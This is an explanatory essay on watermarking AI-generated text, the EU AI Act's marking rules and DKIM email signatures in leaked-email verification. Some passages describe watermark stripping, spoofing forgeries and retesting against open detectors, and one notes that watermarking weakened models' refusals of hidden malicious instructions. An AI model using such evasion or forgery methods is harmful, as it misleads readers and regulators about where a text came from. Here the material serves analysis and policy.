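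At each step, the software uses the key to sort the vocabulary into blocks and fill in a table that has a row for each block and a fixed number of columns. It then matches blocks to columns in a way that makes high table values more likely without exceeding the budget or changing the model's overall probabilities. It selects a column, draws a block according to the matching, and draws a token from that block. The detector checks whether the tokens fall in blocks with unusually high values.

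The extra variety makes the watermark harder to detect. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026) study long texts that people have edited. They assume that in a text of n tokens, a fraction n^(−p) keep their mark after editing, and that the language model departs from its most likely token with probability about n^(−q), so larger values of p and q mean less signal. A detector can find Aaronson's mark if 2p + q < 1, but it can find textGrain's only if p + q < 1/2, which is a stricter condition whenever q is above zero.

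With 10,000 tokens and a favourite token with a 90% probability, q is 0.25. Under the formulas, the limit is then roughly 3% of tokens with their mark intact for Aaronson's rule and 10% for textGrain. The theorem describes text length tending to infinity, so these percentages only illustrate the gap. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee blame the fixed number of columns, not the budget itself, because they constructed a scheme with the same budget that stayed detectable where textGrain did not.

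The difference between watermarking methods may not matter for unedited answers of ordinary length. Sander and colleagues had an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, write 200-token explanations for a lay reader. They adjusted the methods to produce equally varied answers and set the detectors' false positive rate at 0.1%. The detectors found 89% of the explanations marked with SynthID-Text, 89% with textGrain, and 91% with Meta's own TextSeal2.

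The results were much worse with speculative decoding, a common way of speeding up a model. A small model drafts several tokens at a time, and the large model accepts them or replaces the first one it rejects. About a third of the tokens in Meta's experiments came from such replacements, and in many schemes the replacements lose the watermark or carry it under a different key. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, compared with 89% for TextSeal2. OpenAI's procedure for this case raised textGrain to 84%, but it accepted fewer drafted tokens, so each round produced 5% fewer tokens.

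These are among the newest published tests of SynthID-Text, and a competitor ran them. Mistral's tests in December 2026 used 256-token texts and the same 0.1% false positive rate. They detected 91–95% of texts marked with Mistral's method, a higher rate than for SynthID-Text, textGrain and TextSeal2. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it had tried. Each of the three companies that ran comparisons ranked its own method at or near the top, so the ranking deserves little trust. The overall detection rate of around 90% for a few hundred tokens of loose, unedited prose is more trustworthy.

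### OpenAI's detection figures

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports results from OpenAI's own tests. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages with 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those with 400. It did "substantially" worse on mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. OpenAI set a target false positive rate of 1%, ten times as lenient as Meta's, but its detection rate at 200 tokens was lower. Different models, subjects and settings probably explain the difference, so the detection rate in one test is a poor predictor of the rate for another kind of text.

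Detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. Editing weakens the signal by more than the share of words changed, because the detector recomputes the key's numbers from the preceding words, so one changed word also spoils the check on the next few. OpenAI warns that good results under ideal conditions do not guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

The deployments also differ in reach. OpenAI is adding the mark for eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, while business customers elsewhere who use its models through the API have to switch it on. Anthropic marks text worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the mark now also covers older models, but six of them may not carry it reliably if a developer changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic's explanations don't include detection rates for Claude.

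Few readers can use either detector, because both companies currently limit access to approved organisations. Stellman (2026) makes this point about Claude's detector in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. The local newspaper might qualify for Claude's detector as a media organisation, but the blogger who paraphrased its article probably would not.

### What a positive result is worth

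Even with a 1% false positive rate, fewer than 99% of positive results may be right, because that share depends on how common marked text is among the texts tested. Suppose the newspaper gets access to OpenAI's detector and tests 10,000 readers' letters of 200 tokens each. The table uses the detection rates of 80% for unedited text and 17% for edited text, on the assumption that both apply to letters of this length at a false positive rate of exactly 1%.

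| Letters with a watermark | Edited? | Marked letters reported | Unmarked letters reported | Reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | No | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 1,000 (10%) | Yes | 170 | 90 | 65% |
| 100 (1%) | No | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 100 (1%) | Yes | 17 | 99 | 15% |

If one letter in a hundred has a watermark, more than half of the letters flagged as watermarked don't have one, even when nobody has edited the text. An editor who rejected every flagged letter would turn away 99 people who had not used an OpenAI model. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, even a 1% false positive rate is probably too high for uses such as education.

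A stricter threshold would make the reports much more reliable. If the detector found 89% of marked letters at a false positive rate of 0.1%, as in Meta's test without speculative decoding, it would report 89 marked letters and about 10 unmarked ones, so 90% of the reports would be right. The newspaper would also have to test for each company's watermark separately, because each has its own key. Four detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, would together report about 4% of the unmarked letters.

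The stated rate also has to hold for the texts being tested. SynthID-Text's published detector includes a classifier trained on examples. *TextSeal* (2026) avoids this, partly because such a classifier learns the patterns of its training texts. *TextSeal*'s score, like the one in the worked example, compares a text's total with the total expected by chance.

### Stripping and spoofing

Ordinary editing can strip a watermark. Anthropic expects some of the mark to survive light editing but none to survive a rewrite that replaces every word. Rijo reports that most of OpenAI's mark disappears when someone rewords or translates the text. In the plant example, a human paraphrase of an AI summary could keep the summary's false statement about layoffs but lose its watermark. A translation by another company's model would also replace every word, and any mark in the translation would be that company's.

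Deliberate attacks also work. The United Nations University describes a technique, presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, that removes most of the watermark from some schemes while keeping the text's meaning. *EntroBench*, by Qin, Tu and colleagues, compared eight watermarking methods on seven tasks that allowed different amounts of freedom in wording, and found that the methods performed inconsistently across these levels. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, notes that removing a watermark takes many changes and could make the text worse. That may deter people who care about the quality of the prose, but it won't deter spammers.

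Spoofing is more worrying for provenance because it produces a misleading positive result, not just a missing one. *DITTO* (2025) reports a spoofing attack on SynthID-Text in which forgers without the key produced texts that passed the detector about as well as genuinely marked ones. A digital signature does not fail this way unless someone steals the private key. Someone who wanted to discredit the newspaper's report could publish a false version with a forged watermark and cite the detector's result as evidence that an AI had made the story up.

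Keeping the key secret makes forgery harder but also prevents readers from checking results themselves. TextSeal2 uses two keys as a compromise. The company can publish one, so that anyone can run a weaker test, and keep the other secret for full verification. It can also use the secret key to detect attempts to manipulate the public part of the signal.

### Whether watermarks make the writing worse

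When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, the strongest objections came from people who care about prose. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, argued that a tool must not give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. Critics responded that models already choose words partly at random. Gruber (2026), in *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text*, replied that he knew this, but that the randomness is meant to improve the writing, since a model that always picks the most likely word becomes predictable and gets stuck.

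Anthropic says the watermark changes only where the random numbers come from. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice, which makes no difference to the players. The watermark also doesn't make Claude use words that were not already candidates, such as "nubilous" for "overcast".

The mathematics mostly supports Anthropic. In the one-layer tournament with two equally likely words, "grey" wins 75% of the time if the key favours it and 25% of the time if the key favours "overcast". Averaged over all possible keys, its chance is still 50%. But a company uses a particular key, perhaps for a long time, and under that key the same word has the advantage every time the choice follows "was cold and". Someone reading a single answer can't notice this, but people who ask the same question may get answers that are more alike than they should be. For this reason, Sander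 and colleagues treat preserving the probabilities and maintaining variety under a fixed key as separate requirements.

SynthID-Text also has a mode that gives up a little quality for easier detection, according to a press summary from Nature Asia. The evidence that SynthID-Text preserves quality comes from its other mode, which is distortion-free. Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. People who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. Anthropic says its internal tests also found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Mistral found no significant difference with its own method, including on tests of models working as agents.

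The main evidence on the other side concerns behaviour, not style. Lasso Security's *The Provenance Tax* reports tests of SynthID-Text on six models. The watermark changed how often the models called software tools correctly and weakened their refusals of malicious instructions hidden in their input. On some models, it changed behaviour more than changing the temperature did. Lasso sells security products for AI agents, so it has an interest in finding such risks. New random draws will also change some individual results, so the comparison with temperature is more informative than the raw number of changes.

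Keyvan (2026), in *AI text watermarking and quality loss*, notes that much of the argument was about how to define or measure quality. Thumbs-up ratings can rule out a large average loss, but they would probably miss slightly duller adjectives, the kind of loss that bothers Gruber. For ordinary answers, the evidence favours Anthropic's view that readers cannot tell watermarked text from unwatermarked text. The evidence is weaker for agents, where a single token can decide which command runs.

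### What a detected mark and a missing mark show

A detected Claude watermark shows that Claude probably chose many of the words in a passage, but not that Claude was the original author. If the newspaper used Claude to translate its plant article into German, the translation would carry a mark throughout, because Claude chose every word. The facts would still have come from the union official and the original wording from the reporter. Anthropic says the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

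A watermark does not show that a passage is unchanged. Somebody could replace "400" with "340" in a long watermarked article, and the detector would still find the watermark, because one word makes almost no difference to the total score. If the article had a content credential, the same change would mean that the text no longer matched the hash. A watermark also does not identify a user or organisation.

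A missing watermark is weaker evidence than a detected one, because the text may have come from a person or another company's model. It may also have come from Claude but be too short, too heavily edited or too constrained by facts for the detector to find the mark. Text from ChatGPT may have no mark because the user was outside the EU. In the example of the letters, if 10% have an OpenAI watermark, a negative result lowers the chance that a given letter is one of them to about 2% when the letters are unedited, but only to about 8.5% when a quarter of the words have been changed.

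## The EU rule that AI-generated text must be marked

Anthropic and OpenAI both cite the EU's AI Act as the reason for their text watermarks. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its transparency article, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. Two paragraphs of Article 50 concern text. They bind different parties, so a text can fall under one, both or neither.

### A hidden mark and a visible label

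Article 50(2) applies to providers, the companies that offer AI systems under their own name. They must mark the output in a machine-readable format, one that software can find and read. They must also make the output detectable as artificial.

Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations and professionals that use AI systems in their work. If they publish AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, they must add a visible label. If the local newspaper's website ran the AI summary of its plant article, the AI company would have to add the hidden mark and the newspaper the label. A hobby blogger would not have to add a label, because the Act does not treat private users as deployers.

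The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these paragraphs, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A provider outside the EU must comply if people use its output inside the EU. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million risks up to €120,000.

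*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers four extra months to mark the output of systems already on the EU market before 2 August 2026. The extension ended on 2 December, as *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that day. Publishers got no extension, and they must label an article published in September even if an AI system wrote it in July. Providers, however, need not go back and mark old output.

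According to the European Commission, the marking duty does not cover source code, single words, image captions, a model's intermediate reasoning, or messages between AI agents that no person reads.

### "Technically feasible"

The Act requires providers' marks and detectors to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, 2026). This qualification matters more for text than for images, because text watermarks are weak on short or factual passages and rewriting removes them.

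The European Commission treats feasibility as objective. A start-up is not excused because it lacks engineers, but no provider has to use a method that nobody has developed or brought to market. Providers may take costs into account, and they must update their methods as the accepted state of the art advances. So a company does not break the law merely because its watermark disappears in translation, if no mature method would have survived translation either.

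The clause gives less protection to a company that marks its text but provides no way to detect the mark. The guidelines treat marking and detection as two parts of one duty, so a provider that only marks its text has not complied.

### What the Code of Practice requires for text

The details are in the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the European Commission published on 10 June 2026. Six independent experts led the drafting and more than 187 participants contributed, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page of the same name. The Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

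Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission, companies that sign can point to the Code's measures as evidence that they comply, while others must show each national authority that their own methods are adequate. Lawyers disagree about how much protection this gives. Before the Commission approved the Code, Verfassungsblog expected adherence to create a presumption of compliance. *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a guide by the German law firm Gleiss Lutz, says there is no genuine presumption and regulators can still find that a company that followed the Code violated the law.

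For most content, including text in a file format that can hold metadata, the Code requires both a watermark and digitally signed metadata, such as a content credential. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer pasted into a message, has nowhere to put metadata, so it needs only the watermark. The drafters evidently did not expect providers to rely on C2PA's invisible characters to carry metadata in such text.

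The Code also sets a threshold of 200 tokens. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), another law firm's summary, describes it as an exemption, so providers need not watermark anything shorter. Gleiss Lutz interprets it as still requiring a watermark on short texts, but allowing a less reliable one. The difference hardly matters for the plant sentence, which is too short for a detector anyway. Most headlines, social media posts and single claims are also below the threshold.

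Providers must also offer a detector. According to the IPTC, it can be a public standard that others build into their own tools, software, or an online service. It must generally be free, but a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge someone who makes excessive requests if the detector is expensive to run. Regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and civil society groups always get free and unlimited access.

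By 2 February 2027 the watermark detectors must also be interoperable, so that a reader with a suspicious text does not have to try each company's tool in turn. Freshfields lists four permitted routes:

1. a standard interface that passes each query to the right company's detector
2. a "signpost" in the content that anyone can read and that identifies the detector to use
3. a shared detector that a consortium of signatories runs
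4. any other solution that makes detection comparably interoperable.

A signpost showing which company's detector to use is easy to add to an image file. In free-form text, it would have to be either a second, public watermark, with all the weaknesses of the first, or a string of invisible characters that many programs delete. Without a signpost, the standard interface has to query every company's detector.

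### Why no single method is enough

While the experts were drafting the Code, the Commission also paid for a study of what was possible for text. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, sorted the available techniques into five methods:

- watermarking
- metadata, including signed content credentials
- logging, in which the provider keeps a record of its output for later comparison
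- AI-text detection, which looks for a model's habits of style and needs no mark
- structural marking, which the study recommends for open-weight models, the kind that anyone can download and run.

Open-weight models need separate treatment because the user controls the software that picks each token and can therefore switch off a watermark.

The study assessed these methods against five requirements drawn from the Act. Effectiveness is how well a method separates AI-generated from human text. Robustness covers the method's maturity and how well the mark survives editing. Reliability covers consistency across uses and how hard the mark is to forge. Accessibility means people can run the check and understand the result. Interoperability means one check can work for every provider. No method met all five requirements. Every method could meet the accessibility requirement, but none could be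 interoperable unless providers agreed with one another and with regulators.

The main obstacle is a conflict between robustness and resistance to forgery. Suppose an AI company's model writes a watermarked 500-word report on the plant. To be useful, the watermark has to survive an editor's light changes. But then it also survives when a forger changes only "400" to "40", and the detector will attribute the false report to the company's model. A digital signature stops this forger, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the visible words without the signature. Puccetti calls the first attack spoofing and the second scrubbing, which is equivalent to stripping.

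I think this conflict is hard to avoid, because the forger changes less of the text than the honest editor does. A mark that survived the editor's changes but broke under the forger's would have to depend on what the sentences mean.

The Code requires both marks together for structured files, but according to the study, an attacker can delete the credential and then alter the text. The detector then finds the watermark and no credential, just as it would in an honest copy of the text. Credentials don't normally stay attached when people copy text, so a missing one isn't a sign of tampering.

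The Commission's later guidelines use the same words a little differently, defining reliability as accuracy under normal conditions and covering attacks under robustness. A company that reports a "reliable" mark in this sense may have shown nothing about forgery.

For interoperability, the study describes a centralised verifier that a trusted authority would set up and providers could choose to join. A reader would submit a text through a public page. The verifier would check for authentic metadata and, if it found none, send the text to every participating provider's detector. In a decentralised version, several trusted third parties would do the same work, with less standardisation. The Code's shared detector and standard interface closely resemble these proposals.

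Checking a text with every provider raises the chance of a false positive. If twenty companies take part and each detector has a false positive rate of 1%, with independent errors, about 18% of unmarked texts will be falsely flagged at least once. At a rate of 0.1%, about 2% will. Each company would also receive every text that anyone checked, including private letters. The guidelines require providers to delete personal data once detection is finished, but a reader would have to trust all twenty to do it.

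### The proofread email and the approved article

Both duties have exemptions, which together produce some odd results. Article 50(2) does not apply when an AI system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's input. The European Commission gives grammar correction, spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing and translation as examples. Summaries need a mark, and so do paraphrases that change the style, structure and meaning.

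Article 50(4) exempts a text if two conditions hold. First, a person with relevant knowledge must have reviewed its substance, or an editor with the power to change or reject it must have exercised control. Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, with contact details that readers can easily find. The review must include fact-checking. A spellcheck or a quick look at articles that another AI system has edited is not enough. The exemption lapses if AI changes the substance after the editor has signed off.

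The table applies these rules to texts of more than 200 tokens.

| Text | Hidden mark from the provider | Visible label from the publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Private email that an AI tool proofread | Not required | Not required |
| AI translation of the plant article, unchecked, on a news site | Not required | Required |
| AI summary of the plant article, unchecked, on a news site | Required | Required |
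| AI-written plant article that an editor fact-checked and approved | Required | Not required |
| AI-written fantasy novel | Required | Not required |
| Chatbot's news summary for a single user | Required | Not required |

The label for the unchecked translation is an inference. The guidelines list AI translations reviewed by a person among the texts that qualify for the editorial exemption, which implies that unreviewed translations do not qualify.

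In practice the hidden mark goes further than the law requires. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that Anthropic applies its watermark at the level of the model, which cannot distinguish writing a full draft from correcting a comma. The headline overstates the problem, because Anthropic expects a proofread email to contain little or none of the mark, since nearly all the words are still the writer's. Translation is a better example. A long letter that Claude translates is marked throughout, although the Commission counts translation as exempt. Meanwhile, a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article without telling its readers if an editor has checked it.

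The Next Web concludes that the rule and companies' compliance with it work against each other. That seems too harsh, because the two duties have different purposes. The hidden mark records how a text was made, and the approved article still carries it unless the editor rewrote the text heavily. The label warns readers that nobody has taken responsibility for the content. A reader who wants to know whether 400 jobs were lost needs that warning less when an editor has taken responsibility.

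The rule's weak point is enforcement. Freshfields notes that publishers who follow the Code must document their review process and name the responsible person, but need not record the review of each article. An outsider would therefore find it hard to prove that an editor skipped a review. The summer supplement with the invented books shows how an article can go unreviewed. The supplement would have needed a label in the EU if book recommendations count as a matter of public interest.

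People also worry that the excess marking will stigmatize anyone who uses AI. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) describes widespread anger at Anthropic's announcement, even though Google appeared to be doing something similar already. Writing for IBM in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here’s what you need to know*, Bergmann (2026) attributes the fear of stigma to a misunderstanding of how the mark works. Bergmann is right about the mathematics, but a teacher who sees a positive result on a translated essay may not know that the student wrote the original. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, expects this kind of watermark to flag some text it shouldn't and miss some it should.

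### Who marks text, and who can check it

By 18 November 2026 the Code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission. The providers' section had 103, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. DeepSeek and xAI are not on the list, though the law binds them too if people in the EU use their models' output. The publishers' section had 219, including the Lithuanian news sites 15min and Delfi, the National Bank of Romania and the European Court of Auditors. News organisations may see little reason to sign. The law firm Gleiss Lutz thinks signing adds limited value for media companies whose editorial processes already provide enough transparency.

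A company that has signed the Code does not necessarily mark text today. In mid-August, The Next Web found that Anthropic was the only large laboratory marking text to comply with the European rules. Google had watermarked Gemini's answers since 2024, but had not introduced text marking specifically to comply. OpenAI began marking text for eligible users in the EU in October. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. The largest remaining gap is open-weight models, for which The Next Web calls the duty close to unenforceable.

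Checking a text for a mark is harder than marking it. In August, the investor Bill Gurley objected that Anthropic would become "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if only it could read the mark. Anthropic replied that it would release a free detection service for anyone to use, but in December its detector and OpenAI's were still open only to approved organisations. Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*, reports that Aaronson, who had proposed the basic idea of such watermarks, was "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

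The Commission's documents seem to conflict. The guidelines require a provider to make detection available to anyone who might be exposed to the content. The Code allows restrictions on access, although law firms disagree about how far they go. PLMJ, a Portuguese firm, writes that access to less reliable mechanisms will be restricted to specialists, and gives watermark detection in free-form text as an example. Gleiss Lutz describes a narrower, optional restriction for cases such as very short texts, on the ground that experts are better equipped to handle doubtful results. If PLMJ is right, the Code denies most readers access to detection that the guidelines require providers to offer them.

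There are respectable arguments for restricting access to detectors. Many positive results can be wrong, as in the example of the readers' letters, and an angry reader with a detector could seriously harm a human writer. An open detector also helps attackers, who can edit a text and retest it until the mark disappears. But a detector with a strict threshold is accurate enough to be useful on an unedited article of several hundred words, and Aaronson's complaint seems justified. Ball calls the present arrangement "Machine-Only Transparency" because a company can meet the letter of the law while the reader learns nothing.

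Independent testing has focused mostly on images. Indicator examined the detection tools of thirteen companies and concluded that they need work. It left out Anthropic because Anthropic does not generate photorealistic images or videos.

### China and California

By contrast, China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since 1 September 2025, require a visible notice at the beginning or end of an AI-generated text, or at a suitable point in the middle. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata, with the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A user who accepts responsibility for labelling the text can ask for it without the visible notice, and the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

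The Chinese rules also require online platforms to check uploaded files for the hidden label and tell readers that content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected of being so. The EU only encourages platforms to preserve and read providers' marks. An ordinary reader can see the Chinese notice without a detector, which makes it more useful to them than a watermark, but it is also easier to remove. Anyone who copies a paragraph from the middle of a labelled article leaves behind both the notice and the metadata, whereas a watermark in a long paragraph would remain in the copied text.

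California's AI Transparency Act does not cover text. It requires providers with at least a million users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to give the public a free detection tool. Providers must therefore give Californians a way to check a picture of the closed plant, but not a chatbot's article about it. Excluding text avoids promising a test that works poorly on short passages, but it also means the law does nothing about false written claims.

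### What a mark says about a claim

None of these laws requires a record of where a statement came from. The European Commission says that the marking duty focuses on how content was created, "not on who created the content", and that detectors should not process information about the creator. Providers do not have to keep a history of the text's origin and edits. The Code encourages them to add the name of the system, the company and the time to the metadata, but free-form text has no metadata.

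Suppose the AI summary of the plant article is long enough to carry a watermark, and the news site that publishes it adds the required label. The watermark and label correctly identify the text as AI-generated, but they don't lead the reader back to the newspaper or the union official, or show that "laid off" has no support in the original. An accurate summary would have the same watermark and label. A person who invented a figure of 900 jobs and typed it by hand would not need either.

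Only the editorial exemption concerns whether the text is true, because it requires someone to check the facts. But it also removes the label, so a reader who finds an unlabelled article about the plant cannot tell whether a person wrote it, an editor checked a machine's draft, or the publisher ignored the law.

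## Signed email and what it has proved

Ordinary email often carries a checkable link between a text and an identified source, which AI labels lack. When someone sends a message through Gmail, Google's server adds a digital signature that ties the text to the domain gmail.com, though few senders know about it. The system is called DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and its designers began work around 2004 to stop spammers from forging other people's addresses. Journalists have repeatedly checked these signatures years after the emails were sent, a use the designers did not plan for, and their results show how much a signature on text can prove.

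### One signed message

The standard, by Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy (2011), *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures*, follows one message from Joe SixPack to Suzie Q. The subject is "Is dinner ready?" and the body contains a text claim, "We lost the game." Joe writes from football.example.com, and the outgoing server of example.com signs the message:

1. It hashes the body, from "Hi." to "Joe."
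2. It chooses which header fields to protect. Here they are the sender, recipient, subject, date, message number and a line recording which server accepted the message.
3. It writes a new header field containing the body hash, the list of protected fields, the domain and the name of a key, "brisbane".
4. It hashes the protected fields together with this new field, signs the result with the domain's private key and adds the signature.

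The second hash covers the first, so a single signature protects both the headers and the body.

Suzie's mail server looks up the matching public key in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, under brisbane._domainkey.example.com. No certification authority is involved. Whoever controls the DNS entries for example.com decides which keys count as the domain's. A domain can have several keys, each with its own name, called a selector, which makes it easy to replace one.

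Mail servers sometimes alter messages slightly in transit, so DKIM normalises the text before hashing it. The signer first converts all line endings to the form email uses, then applies one of two methods to the body. The simple method ignores only blank lines at the end. The relaxed method also ignores spaces at the ends of lines and reduces any run of spaces or tabs to a single space. If a server adds a space after the line "Are you hungry yet?", the signature fails under the simple method and passes under the relaxed one. The relaxed method tolerates some changes in spacing that would break a C2PA credential in plain text.

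The signature may cover less than the reader sees. The sender's address is the only header field that the signer must include, and if the subject is unsigned, a spammer can resend the message with a new subject. A signer can also limit the hash to the first part of the body so that mailing lists can add a footer, but this lets an attacker add text that hides the original. Anyone who relies on a signed email should check which parts were signed.

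### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature on Joe's message shows that a server with example.com's key signed this body and these headers. It does not show that Joe typed the message, because someone else may have had his password, and a server's administrator can send validly signed mail from any address on it. The signature also does not show whether the message's claim that the team lost is true.

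Crocker and colleagues write that DKIM is "not intended to provide strong cryptographic proof" of authorship or contents. They refer readers who need such proof to OpenPGP and S/MIME, which let people sign messages with their own keys.

The signing domain need not match the sender's address either. A spammer could put someone else's address on a message and sign it with their own domain, and the signature would be valid. A companion system, DMARC, checks that the visible address matches an authenticated domain. Someone examining a leaked email has to make the same comparison.

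A failed check is much weaker evidence than a successful one. ProPublica's *Authenticating Email Using DKIM and ARC* warns reporters that a failure does not show that anyone tampered with the message. The mail server may have removed a space, or the domain may have since replaced its key.

### Podesta's emails

In 2016 WikiLeaks published emails that hackers had stolen from the Gmail account of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. In one, Donna Brazile, who later became interim head of the Democratic National Committee, appeared to pass on a debate question in advance. Brazile said the email had been "doctored".

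Robert Graham, who writes the security blog Errata Security (2016), downloaded the raw message and opened it in an email program with a DKIM checker. The signature was valid. Graham then added "MAKE AMERICA GREAT AGAIN" at the top, and the check failed. Graham told Fox News that the work took less than five minutes.

The valid signature on the text came from the campaign's server at hillaryclinton.com. When a reply quotes an earlier message, the signature shows that the replier's server sent the quoted words, but not that the quotation is accurate. In this case a false quotation would have had to come from the campaign itself, which is hard to believe.

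A thief with the signing key could have forged the emails and backdated them. *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered* (Levine, 2016), a post to a cryptography mailing list, reported valid signatures on a couple of the Podesta messages. Levine thought that even a government would find the messages hard to alter, and later added that the hackers had tricked Podesta into giving them access to his account and that there was no evidence of a break-in at Gmail. Callas (2016), in a reply under the same title, was less comfortable because signing keys had long been on mail servers exposed to the internet.

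Most of the collection could not be verified. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks* tested nearly 23,000 emails from the first 13 releases. About a quarter passed, a quarter failed, and half came from systems that did not sign their emails. The outlet is partisan, but anyone could repeat the test on the published files. It said the most likely reason for the failures was that keys had changed, and about half of the failed messages dated from 2007 to 2014. The failed messages included Foot Locker advertisements, which a forger would have had little reason to alter.

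### Hunter Biden's laptop

In October 2020, while Joe Biden was running for president, the New York Post published an email said to come from his son Hunter's laptop. The newspaper presented it as evidence that a man named Pozharskyi had met Joe Biden. It published the email as a PDF, which showed the words but not the signature. Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate leaked emails* (2020) pointed out that anyone able to export the PDF could also have saved the raw message, and that mail from Pozharskyi's Gmail account would have had a valid signature when sent.

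Later that month, Graham received the raw email and verified it. Google had stopped using the signing key years before, but as Briggs (2020) recounts, a web search for the key's DNS name turned up old copies. The valid signature was strong evidence that Gmail had sent the message in 2015, but it could not show whether the meeting took place.

The Washington Post later obtained a copy of the laptop's data and gave it to two experts, Jake Williams and the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green. According to the Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), they verified nearly 22,000 of almost 129,000 emails, or about 17%. Only some email headers contain signatures, and other checks failed because people who handled the drive had damaged files needed for a forensic examination. The experts found no clear evidence of tampering but could not reach a conclusion about most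 of the contents.

A valid signature on one email does not authenticate the other files stored with it. CBS News noted reports that some circulating copies of the laptop data appeared to contain material added after April 2019. The Washington Post therefore also looked for outside confirmation of what the emails described, such as Swedish government records about an office Hunter Biden had rented. Another forensic examiner, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Hunter Biden’s laptop is 100% authentic, forensic examination concludes*, also relied on device identifiers and thousands of photographs, and called DKIM "only a portion" of authenticating email.

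### Why so many checks fail years later

Bloomberg News (2025) had more success validating signatures on thousands of emails to and from the financier Jeffrey Epstein. About 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022 had signatures that still validated. The yearly share rose from about 20% in 2013 to nearly two-thirds by 2020, as more senders adopted DKIM. Many older messages never had a signature.

The reporters also looked at the results of checks that receiving servers had recorded in the headers on delivery. Roush (2025) quotes them in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* as saying that fewer than 1% of those checks had failed. A quarter of Podesta's emails failed when someone tested them years later. The collections differ, but the contrast suggests that most such failures come from lost keys and small changes, not forgery. The recorded results are weaker evidence than a signature,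 since somebody could edit them.

Bloomberg also found that some emails had been deleted. DKIM can't reveal deletions because each signature covers only one message, so a leaker can mislead readers by releasing a selection of genuine emails.

Domain owners normally remove an old public key from the DNS soon after replacing it, so checking an email later requires a saved copy. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a public collection of about a million keys. People have used it to verify some old leaks for the first time. Readers have to trust that the archive's copy of the key is correct, since a forger who slipped in a false key could make fake emails pass the check. Several independent copies of the same key, like those Graham found for Gmail, make such a forgery much less likely.

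If the sender does not sign an email, the recipient's server can sometimes add a signature that can be checked instead. In 2017 ProPublica checked emails from Marc Kasowitz, then one of President Trump's personal lawyers, whose firm did not use DKIM. Google had added a related signature, called ARC, when the emails arrived in the recipient's Gmail account, which showed that the source had passed on exactly what Gmail received.

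### Whether old email should stay provable

Matthew Green thinks a signature should not serve as lasting proof that an email is genuine. In November 2020, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, he asked Google to replace its signing keys every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a signature on an old Gmail message, so a valid signature would no longer prove the message genuine. New mail would be as well protected as before because its key would still be secret.

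Green argues from the purpose of DKIM, which is to let a server check a message when it arrives, usually within minutes or hours. But the signature stays in the mailbox for years, so a thief who breaks in can prove to a newspaper or a blackmail victim that the stolen emails are genuine. Customers never asked for this lasting proof, which came about almost by accident. In 2012 a researcher forged emails from Google's founders and showed that the company's short keys could be cracked within hours. Google switched to much longer keys, which stopped the forgeries but also made the signatures durable. It then used a single key from 2012 to 2016.

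The obvious technical objection is that a thief can act before the key is published, or get a timestamp proving that the signed email existed before then. Green accepts this but considers it a rarer threat than the theft of years of archived mail. *KeyForge*, by Specter, Park and Green, proposes a longer-term solution in which signatures are designed to become forgeable later.

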